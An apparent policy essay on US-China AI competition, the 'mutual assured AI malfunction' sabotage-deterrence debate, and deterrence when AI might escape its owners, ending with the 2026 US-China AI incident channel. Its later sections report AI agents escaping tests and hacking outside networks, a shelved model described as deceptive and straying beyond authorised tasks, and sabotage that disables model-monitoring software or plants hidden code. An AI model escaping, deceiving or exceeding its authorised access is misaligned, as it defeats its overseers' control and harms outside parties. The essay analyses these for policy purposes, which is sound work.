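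The shortage of computing capacity already affects Chinese developers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other organisations run it on their own machines. The Horinger campus is still big enough for training. If a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days, the campus could complete two and a half such runs in that time. Its limited capacity is therefore a much greater handicap for a company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people than for one that wants to train a single powerful model.

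### Whether a small lead can grow

A bomb helps its makers design the next one only through what they learn from testing it, but AI can do some of the research that produces better AI, so a small lead could compound. Suppose a follower always stays exactly three months behind. If AI made research five times as fast, those three months would contain as much progress as fifteen months do today, so the gap in ability would be five times as large even though the lag in time looked no worse.

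Raschka's scores may show such a pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the leaders and scores 31 points lower than the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo is another 84 days behind and scores 14 points lower than Kimi. But scores jump whenever a company releases a model, so two intervals are too few to establish a trend. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to the use of AI in research, which is better evidence that the feedback has started.

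Followers can share in the acceleration if they can rent the leader's model, distil it or download an open one. The leader can prevent much of this by keeping its best systems for its own researchers, but it would lose sales. A shortage of chips may also limit the acceleration. Testing a new idea often requires a large experiment, and a thousand automated researchers would have to wait if no chips were free. That would slow the leader, but it would slow a rival with a seventh of the chips even more. A compounding lead is therefore most plausible for a country that is ahead in both models and compute, currently the United States.

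### What "latent" would mean for AI

A latent AI state would have chips, data centres and engineers but no frontier model of its own. Counting computer science graduates would be a poor way to identify such states, and would repeat the mistake that Sagan criticised in the counts based on steel and cars. Counting large chip clusters would be better. A state with 32,000 H100s and people who had trained a large model before might produce a powerful one within a year.

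But a latent AI state could not wait as a latent nuclear state can, because chips become outdated much faster than plutonium does and the most advanced AI keeps improving. The state would have to keep buying chips to stay as close to the leading systems, and if the chips came from the United States, the US government could block further sales.

Latency would also be a weaker deterrent in AI. A threat to build a model would frighten few rivals when anyone can download one that is three months behind. The state could threaten to use AI on a large scale only if it already had the compute. It would also struggle to demonstrate restraint. A government with an enrichment plant can admit inspectors and avoid work on explosives, but one with a data centre has no comparably clear way to prove that its work is civilian. A large cluster could provoke an attack, as Iraq's reactor did, if a rival saw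 it as the last step before a dangerous superintelligence.

### What each reading implies for policy

An official who gives most weight to the short lag in test scores would plan for everyone to have today's best AI abilities within about a year. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributes this view to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026 the agencies warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats, and Uren thinks they believe that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. On this view, a six-month lead is mainly a chance for defenders to use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open one.

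An official who gives more weight to Horinger would focus on how much AI each country can run, and so would see no reason to panic if a Chinese model matched an American one. The priorities would be to maintain the chip controls and to build data centres and power stations at home. The official could also prepare for rapid spread, because the two policies address different dangers. A criminal group needs few chips to attack a hospital, but an army or a whole economy that relies on AI needs a great many, so chip controls aimed at large clusters can affect the army without doing much about the criminals.

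If leads compound, a three-month lead could be worth almost any effort to protect. An official who believed this would want to guard the weights, tightly limit outside access to stop distillation, and keep the best models for internal research. The same belief would make a rival's three-month lead intolerable and give a government that had fallen behind a reason to sabotage the leader's project while it still could.

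## Mutual assured AI malfunction and the logic of deterrence

A government that falls behind in AI may be tempted to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, three Americans argued that this danger could be a source of stability. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They reasoned that if every major power could wreck its rivals' AI projects, none would dare to race for superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), although MAIM relies on the threat to attack first rather than to retaliate.

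### How mutual assured destruction works

MAD depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive. The United States spreads its weapons among bombers, submarines and missiles in hardened silos, so an attacker would have to destroy all of them at nearly the same moment. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also move some of their missiles on trucks.

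Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out several other conditions for nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so nobody has to argue about whether the enemy has crossed a line. The victim can see the missiles coming in time to respond and knows who fired them. Its retaliation would very probably get through. Both governments know all this in advance, so neither attacks.

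The threat also has to be credible, which is difficult because a leader whose country is already in ruins gains nothing by ruining another. Nuclear powers have prepared to retaliate anyway. If a British submarine commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, they open a letter from the prime minister that may order a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described both arrangements in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast.

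### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. If the rival kept control, it could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control, the system could endanger all countries. They conclude that states will try to disable such a project before it succeeds, and that a government that expects this will not start one. The paper therefore opposes the crash programme that a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier.

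A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and then covertly degrade its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on chip supplies and model poisoning, and lists three nuclear precedents. The Allies sabotaged Germany's atomic research in the Second World War, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States also used them against North Korea's.

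The three men believed that the world already worked this way, because today's large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They wanted governments to make the situation less dangerous by telling each other which AI activities they would not tolerate, and by agreeing on a ladder of responses so that a minor act of sabotage did not start a war. Governments would also avoid fortifying data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspection and other forms of verification would come later.

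### An illustrative model of sabotage

A simple calculation shows when such an attack would make sense. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project is near success, *s* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *R* the expected cost of the rival's retaliation. The state sabotages when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *R*

Set *L* at 100 and compare two methods:

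| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance it works (*s*)** | 30% | 80% |
| **Expected cost of retaliation (*R*)** | 3 | 40 |
| **Worth doing if *p* is above** | 10% | 50% |

A state does nothing if it puts the probability of success, *p*, below 10%. Above that, a cyberattack becomes worthwhile. A missile strike beats doing nothing above 50%, but it beats a cyberattack only once *p* reaches 74%. The escalation ladder therefore works as intended, because milder measures come first and leave time to negotiate.

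Now suppose the state sees its rival buying an enormous number of chips. It had put *p* at 5%, which was too low to justify an attack. It believes that 90% of projects near success would involve such a purchase, but so would 30% of ordinary expansions of cloud computing. By the usual rule for updating probabilities,

new *p* = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

The state now launches a cyberattack, even though the odds are six to one that the project is nowhere near success. If the first estimate had been slightly lower, at 3%, the new *p* would have been about 8% and the state would not have attacked. Two competent analysts could easily differ by that much.

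Better defences can make matters worse by making a missile strike the first worthwhile option. If the rival improved its computer security until only 5% of cyberattacks worked, a cyberattack would not be worthwhile until *p* passed 60%, while a missile strike would be worthwhile at 50%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this danger without the arithmetic, arguing that if covert sabotage stops being feasible, MAIM depends on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

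The model leaves out that a state can wait for better intelligence, which is a reason to hold back. It also leaves out that a rival may attack the state's AI projects first, and fear of this is a reason to strike sooner.

### Seeing what a rival has built

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks *p* is the weak point of the scheme. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that a state can err by attacking a harmless project or by missing a dangerous one. Spies and satellites are best at tracking chips and data centres, but a new algorithm can matter as much as either. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because the company needed much less computing power than they expected.

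Monitoring is also difficult because a breakthrough might be put to use before foreign agencies understood it, and because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models. Spying on these laboratories is provocative, since an agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information about its progress.

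Nuclear history has examples of both detection and misjudgement. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute recounts that some senior Americans still refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. The first superintelligence will leave no such particles to collect. The wartime sabotage of Germany's atomic research is a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because the best-known raid, on a heavy-water plant in Norway, took place in February 1943, months after the German leadership had decided against a full-scale bomb programme.

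In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them as part of their job, and that MAIM would at least give rivals a reason to accept more openness.

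They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but an announced policy of attacking projects that get too close gives every developer a new reason to hide its progress. Openness would help only if governments agreed to it before they had much to hide. Outside estimates are also still crude. In Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus, the upper estimate of computing power was about four times the lower one, and the study did not examine what the chips were being used for.

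### Unclear red lines

Even a government with perfect intelligence would have to decide how much progress was too much. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development to slicing a salami, because each advance is too small to justify a war. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also saw no obvious threshold for an attack. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Mazarr quotes the warning in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

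Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable threshold, which they call an intelligence recursion. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. Another critic, David Abecassis, had objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

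They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive. No rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Governments could make their limits clearer through regular talks, and if talks failed, a first act of minor sabotage would show that a line had been crossed.

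A vague threat works well against acts that a state can simply avoid. States don't disable foreign power grids as part of their normal activities, so a vague warning is enough to keep them well away from doing so. AI companies, however, approach full automation by improving products they already sell and use. If the threat covered only the last stage of this process, governments would have to guess where that stage begins. If it covered an earlier stage, it would apply to work that companies in both countries now regard as normal.

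### Hidden and scattered computers

Sabotage is more likely to work when the target is easy to find and destroy. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to move its data centres underground or divide training among many sites. That state could rebuild what an attacker destroyed, or continue the work elsewhere. The RAND researchers doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

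Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the buildings that house it give off too much heat to be buried easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind while doing so. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a saboteur might not need to destroy anything. A state could plant hidden code in a rival's model, or merely claim that it had, and the rival would hesitate to trust the model with military work.

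The reply is convincing for the very largest projects, but less so for powerful models in general. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy less than 3% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 for 90 days. An attacker could destroy the biggest data centres and still leave many smaller ones capable of such a run. After an attack, the victim would also learn to hide its work. Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

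### Preventing an act and punishing it

Much of the argument about MAIM depends on the difference between two kinds of deterrence. A state can threaten to punish an act, as nuclear powers do, or to make the act fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. MAIM is mainly the second kind. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a state might not know who had attacked its AI project, or might be unable to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters, because the saboteur acts before the danger arrives and does not need the victim to know who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics should not judge it by the requirements of MAD.

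That answers one objection, but RAND raises a more serious one. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop. With invented numbers again, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and that rivals would stop the project nine times in ten. If failure brings no further loss, racing is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state races. If each failure also does 20 worth of harm, through wrecked buildings and the risk of war, racing is worth 10 − 18, or −8, and the state gives up. Denial therefore deters only if it is almost certain to work or does further harm as well.

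Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is useful even against a state that continues despite the threats. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and the threats could steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other governments would have clear evidence of its intentions. They do not think a state would continue under these conditions in practice. But this account credits MAIM with slowing a race and providing warnings, which is a smaller claim than preventing the race.

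The victim of sabotage can also threaten to retaliate against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace lasted because neither superpower could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM asks both to be ready to strike first at any time. The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja retort that these words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. Both descriptions could be accurate in the same crisis, since one government would believe it was being coerced and the other that it was defending itself.

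RAND's alternatives would make AI projects harder to destroy. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while hiding, dispersing and defending enough of their own that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. These proposals are closer to MAD, under which each side protected its weapons so that the other would not be tempted to strike them. But MAD did not need to slow either side down. Two countries with well-defended AI projects might be safe from each other's missiles and still race, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, fortified race to end in panic.

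### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney had trouble telling whether *Superintelligence Strategy* was predicting that states would sabotage each other or advising them to be ready to. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their article, accepted that the paper could have been clearer and said it meant both. Delaney later took the two apart. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three steps:

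| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in them. It would be 51% if each step were 80% likely, and under 13% if each were 50% likely.

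One of Delaney's doubts about the first step is that many influential Chinese people are sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr goes further and expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country ever faces sudden defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier companies plan to automate their research, which could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They add that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

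On the second step, attacking another country's civilian data centres is far outside accepted behaviour, although cyberattacks are already common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change once officials grasp the stakes, and compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The third step could fail if American politicians thought backing down looked weak or took China's warnings for a bluff. It would be more likely to succeed if China offered to limit its own AI in return.

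Delaney leaves open whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the worst danger will want to avoid anything that might start one, while someone who thinks developers need a long delay to make superintelligence safe may accept some missile strikes to get that delay. The answer also depends on how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States.

These views lead to contradictory advice for American officials. Supporters of MAIM would build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see in and, if necessary, interfere. Opponents would fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Officials who followed the first course would find it hard to guard model weights against foreign theft. MAIM's defender replied that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because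 it narrows the gap between the two countries.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The loss from being dominated, *L* in the model, may depend mostly on nuclear weapons. If China could still destroy American cities, an American government with superintelligence would have to respect China's most important interests. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that superior wealth gives a country only limited power over a nuclear state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to dictate to Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most.

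If nuclear deterrence reduced *L* from 100 to 20, a cyberattack would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 50%, and a missile strike never would be. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if AI can defeat a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sole possession of superintelligence might make that possible.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways a country might use AI to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The first is to find and destroy every enemy nuclear weapon at once. AI could combine data from many sensors to search for submarines, but the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile trucks are easier to find, because AI is good at tasks like picking them out of satellite images. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks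 faster, none of which requires advanced technology.

A second way is to cut the links between leaders and their weapons. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible route for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and arrangements such as Britain's letters of last resort would still allow retaliation. The third way is missile defence, which must tell real warheads from decoys in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

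An attacker would need all of this to work the first time, since it cannot rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. A president would have to risk American cities on the belief that a computer had found every weapon. Some strategists reply that the strike need not be perfect, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That view has long influenced American nuclear policy, and AI would make it more tempting.

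The main exception is very rapid progress. Deterrence survives as long as the threatened country can adapt as fast as the leader improves. If it cannot, its weapons may be vulnerable for a time. The country might not notice, because it would see no change if the leader used AI to analyse existing satellite images better. Something similar happened on a smaller scale between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all.

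Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that the cost of countering nuclear arsenals, more than physics, has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead might be able to afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

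His own evidence makes the tenfold saving look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and he expects AI to automate much of both. Even eliminating them would cut costs only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where engineers do some of the work but companies would still have to pay for welders, technicians and materials. Military suppliers have more paperwork to cut, which makes a larger saving more plausible for them.

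Even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could do harm. Both sides of this debate expect threatened countries to build more warheads and make their forces quicker to launch, which would raise the risk of an accident. Pimpale also lists sabotaging the leader's AI training among these countries' options, and says it would work only if they acted early. So a government might turn to MAIM long before it knew whether its nuclear weapons were in danger.

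### What governments have adopted

MAIM is still mainly a theory among writers and researchers. Schmidt once chaired a national commission on AI, but none of the paper's three authors held government office when they published it. Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Analysts cited by the Irregular Warfare Center say the Trump administration's AI Action Plan frames the competition entirely as a race to win.

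American policy overlaps with the other two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which are to keep dangerous AI from spreading and to stay competitive. Export controls on chips serve both purposes, but they began in 2022, well before the paper, and an official can support them without endorsing threats of sabotage. A policy of winning also conflicts with MAIM's central requirement that each country leave its most advanced projects open to interference.

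Officials have said more about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have both committed to human control over decisions to use them, while Russia has been more ambiguous. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions of such control and no means of enforcing it. These commitments concern the use of AI in nuclear forces and do not limit the development of superintelligence.

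Governments may be secretly preparing to sabotage foreign AI projects, as they did with foreign nuclear programmes. Such preparations would support the prediction that states will attack when they feel threatened, but they would do little for deterrence, because a plan cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

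## Deterrence when an AI may escape its owner's control

A government that threatens another with nuclear retaliation or sabotage of its AI projects assumes that someone on the other side can weigh the threat and hold the weapon back. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a bomb has no aims of its own. But an AI system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a system might act against its owner, copy itself to other computers and disregard what happens to the country that built it. Threatening that country would then fail, because the people who feared the threat could no longer stop the system.

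Threats might deter a capable enough AI itself, for example if it valued staying in operation. But nobody has a reliable way to find out what such a system values, and a threat to switch it off is hard to carry out once copies are running in many places. The system would also need to expect that it would be better off holding back. If its developers were going to retrain or delete it anyway, it would lose nothing by trying to escape.

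### Escapes and warnings in 2026

The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which hacked Hugging Face, was one of several such incidents. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed internal tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. By 9 September, Reuters had reported a fourth cybersecurity incident at Anthropic, involving an early version of Claude.

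Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and objects to reading bad intentions into them. He is right that the incidents do not establish malice. The Hugging Face agents were looking for answers to their assignment. For deterrence, though, the motive matters less than the fact that the operators' limits failed.

AI companies have held some models back. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

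On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Its point about internal models is important because the reported break-ins happened during testing, and a company that cancels a release protects its customers but still has the model.

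American officials have left most of the responsibility with the companies. When Axios asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He added that the government reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. But he also said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

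Chinese officials have been similarly divided between alarm and suspicion. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by complaining of "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

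In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder for Americans to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger.

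### How a risk of escape changes the race

If threats cannot deter an AI that has escaped, they have to deter its builder beforehand. A builder that knows its system might escape has less to gain from building it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much that fear would restrain the builder.

Suppose that the first state to build a superintelligence gains 100 if it keeps control, that a state dominated by a rival's superintelligence loses 100, and that every country loses 900 if a superintelligence escapes. If *q* is the chance of an escape, the expected value of building is 100(1 − *q*) − 900*q*. A state with no rival should therefore build only if *q* is below 10%.

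Now suppose that if the state holds back, its rival will build a superintelligence with probability *r*, and that the rival's system is equally likely to escape. Holding back then has an expected cost of *r* × [900*q* + 100(1 − *q*)], so the state will accept a greater risk in order to be first:

| Chance that the rival builds if the state holds back (*r*) | The state builds if the risk of escape (*q*) is below |
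|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

Fear of escape thus restrains a government that expects its rival to hold back, but has little effect on one that expects its rival to go ahead. Bessent's two remarks fit the table. He tells the laboratories to slow down if they might lose control, but he doesn't want the country to lose its lead. The problem is worse than the table shows, because each government is likely to trust its own engineers more than the other side's.

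The risk of escape also makes the rival much readier to attack, even though it barely slows a suspicious builder. If that risk is 10%, the rival's expected loss if the project succeeds rises from 100 to 180. With the same odds and losses for sabotage as in the MAIM example, a cyberattack becomes worthwhile once the rival thinks the project is about 6% likely to be near success, instead of 10%. For a missile strike, the threshold falls from 50% to 28%.

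Sabotage could also cause the escape it was meant to prevent. An attacker who broke into a laboratory's computers might disable the software that monitors the model, or steal the weights and run them with weaker controls. A government that worried mainly about escape would have to count these dangers against any attack, and the calculation above omits them.

### Deterring the builder

The best argument that deterrence still works is that the builders are officials, executives and investors, who can weigh consequences. An escape would harm them too, so they give up less by stopping. In the example, if the risk of escape is 9% and the rival is holding back, building is worth only 10, so a threatened penalty of 11 would be enough to prevent it. The threat would be credible because the state making it would be protecting its own survival.

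That argument assumes the builder agrees about the risk. A builder that puts the chance of escape at 1% values building at 90, so a penalty of 11 would not stop it, and the most confident builders are the most likely to go ahead. Some people work on AI even though they think the risk is high. Biddle quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the odds that AI will exterminate humanity at over 10%. The prospect of losing a data centre may not deter someone who accepts that risk. But people often respond more to a smaller, nearly certain penalty than to a remote catastrophe, so the threat might still influence a company's board or a finance minister.

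The stronger objection is that nobody decides to let an AI escape. A foreign threat may help persuade a government not to start a crash programme for superintelligence, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during ordinary company testing. To deter them, a rival would have had to threaten work that both countries consider normal, before anyone knew which model would get out. Threats can make a company more careful, but it can still misjudge what its model will do.

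### Retaliation after an escape

If an escaped system attacked a country's banks and hospitals, its copies might be running on rented servers in several countries, including the victim's own. The victim could bomb the laboratory that trained the system, but that would not stop the copies and might kill the people who understand them best.

If an AI system attacked another country without its owner's orders, the victim might not know that it had acted alone. A government that had ordered the attack could claim that its model had escaped, and a government whose model really had escaped would struggle to prove it. Early-warning satellites and radar can show where a missile came from, but tracing a cyberattack to a country's model does not show whether anyone in that country intended it.

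A country attacked by an AI could hold the builder responsible whether or not the builder still controlled it. President George W. Bush took this approach after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, saying that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to others. A similar warning about AI would give governments a reason to supervise their laboratories, but it would be much harder to apply to open-weight models. If a stranger in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and then lost control of it, retaliating against China would punish the publisher for something it could no longer prevent.

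Strict responsibility also discourages honesty. A government that expected retaliation for any escape would have good reason to keep quiet about one, just when other countries most needed to know which computers to disconnect.

### Bessent's alert channel

The Trump administration proposed that the US and China warn each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent suggested this "notification mechanism" in talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

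According to Brown, the two men discussed uncontrolled AI agents and the danger that non-state groups would use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were. He said an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change their minds. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

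Beijing did not answer immediately but agreed within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed on that term. Xinhua's announcement called the technology artificial intelligence. Two days later, Guo said China was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for global AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

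Bessent's interview about his plan to propose a notification process appeared on 3 October, a week after this announcement. By then the remaining question was how the channel would work. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed to establish it and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

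Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Afterwards, Bessent instead emphasised an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The alert channel is agreed in principle, but there is no public sign yet that it is in use.

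### The hotline and the accident agreement

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, which was originally a pair of teleprinter links. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to investigate.

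The agreement the two powers signed on 30 September 1971 matches Bessent's proposal more closely, because it set out what each side had to report and do.

| | 1963 hotline | 1971 accident agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Signed memorandum | Signed agreement of unlimited duration | Announcements by both governments |
| **When to use it** | In an emergency, as leaders see fit | After an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; when warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference; before some missile launches | After a "serious incident", not publicly defined |
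| **Duty to prevent accidents** | None | Each side maintains and improves its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use | None announced, though the two sides expect to exchange testing methods |
| **Duty after an accident** | None | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | None announced |

Neither Cold War arrangement required the two sides to trust each other's intentions. The Soviet Union and the United States kept building weapons and threatening each other. But neither wanted a faulty radar or a stolen warhead to start a war, and each was safer if the other's weapons were hard to set off by mistake.

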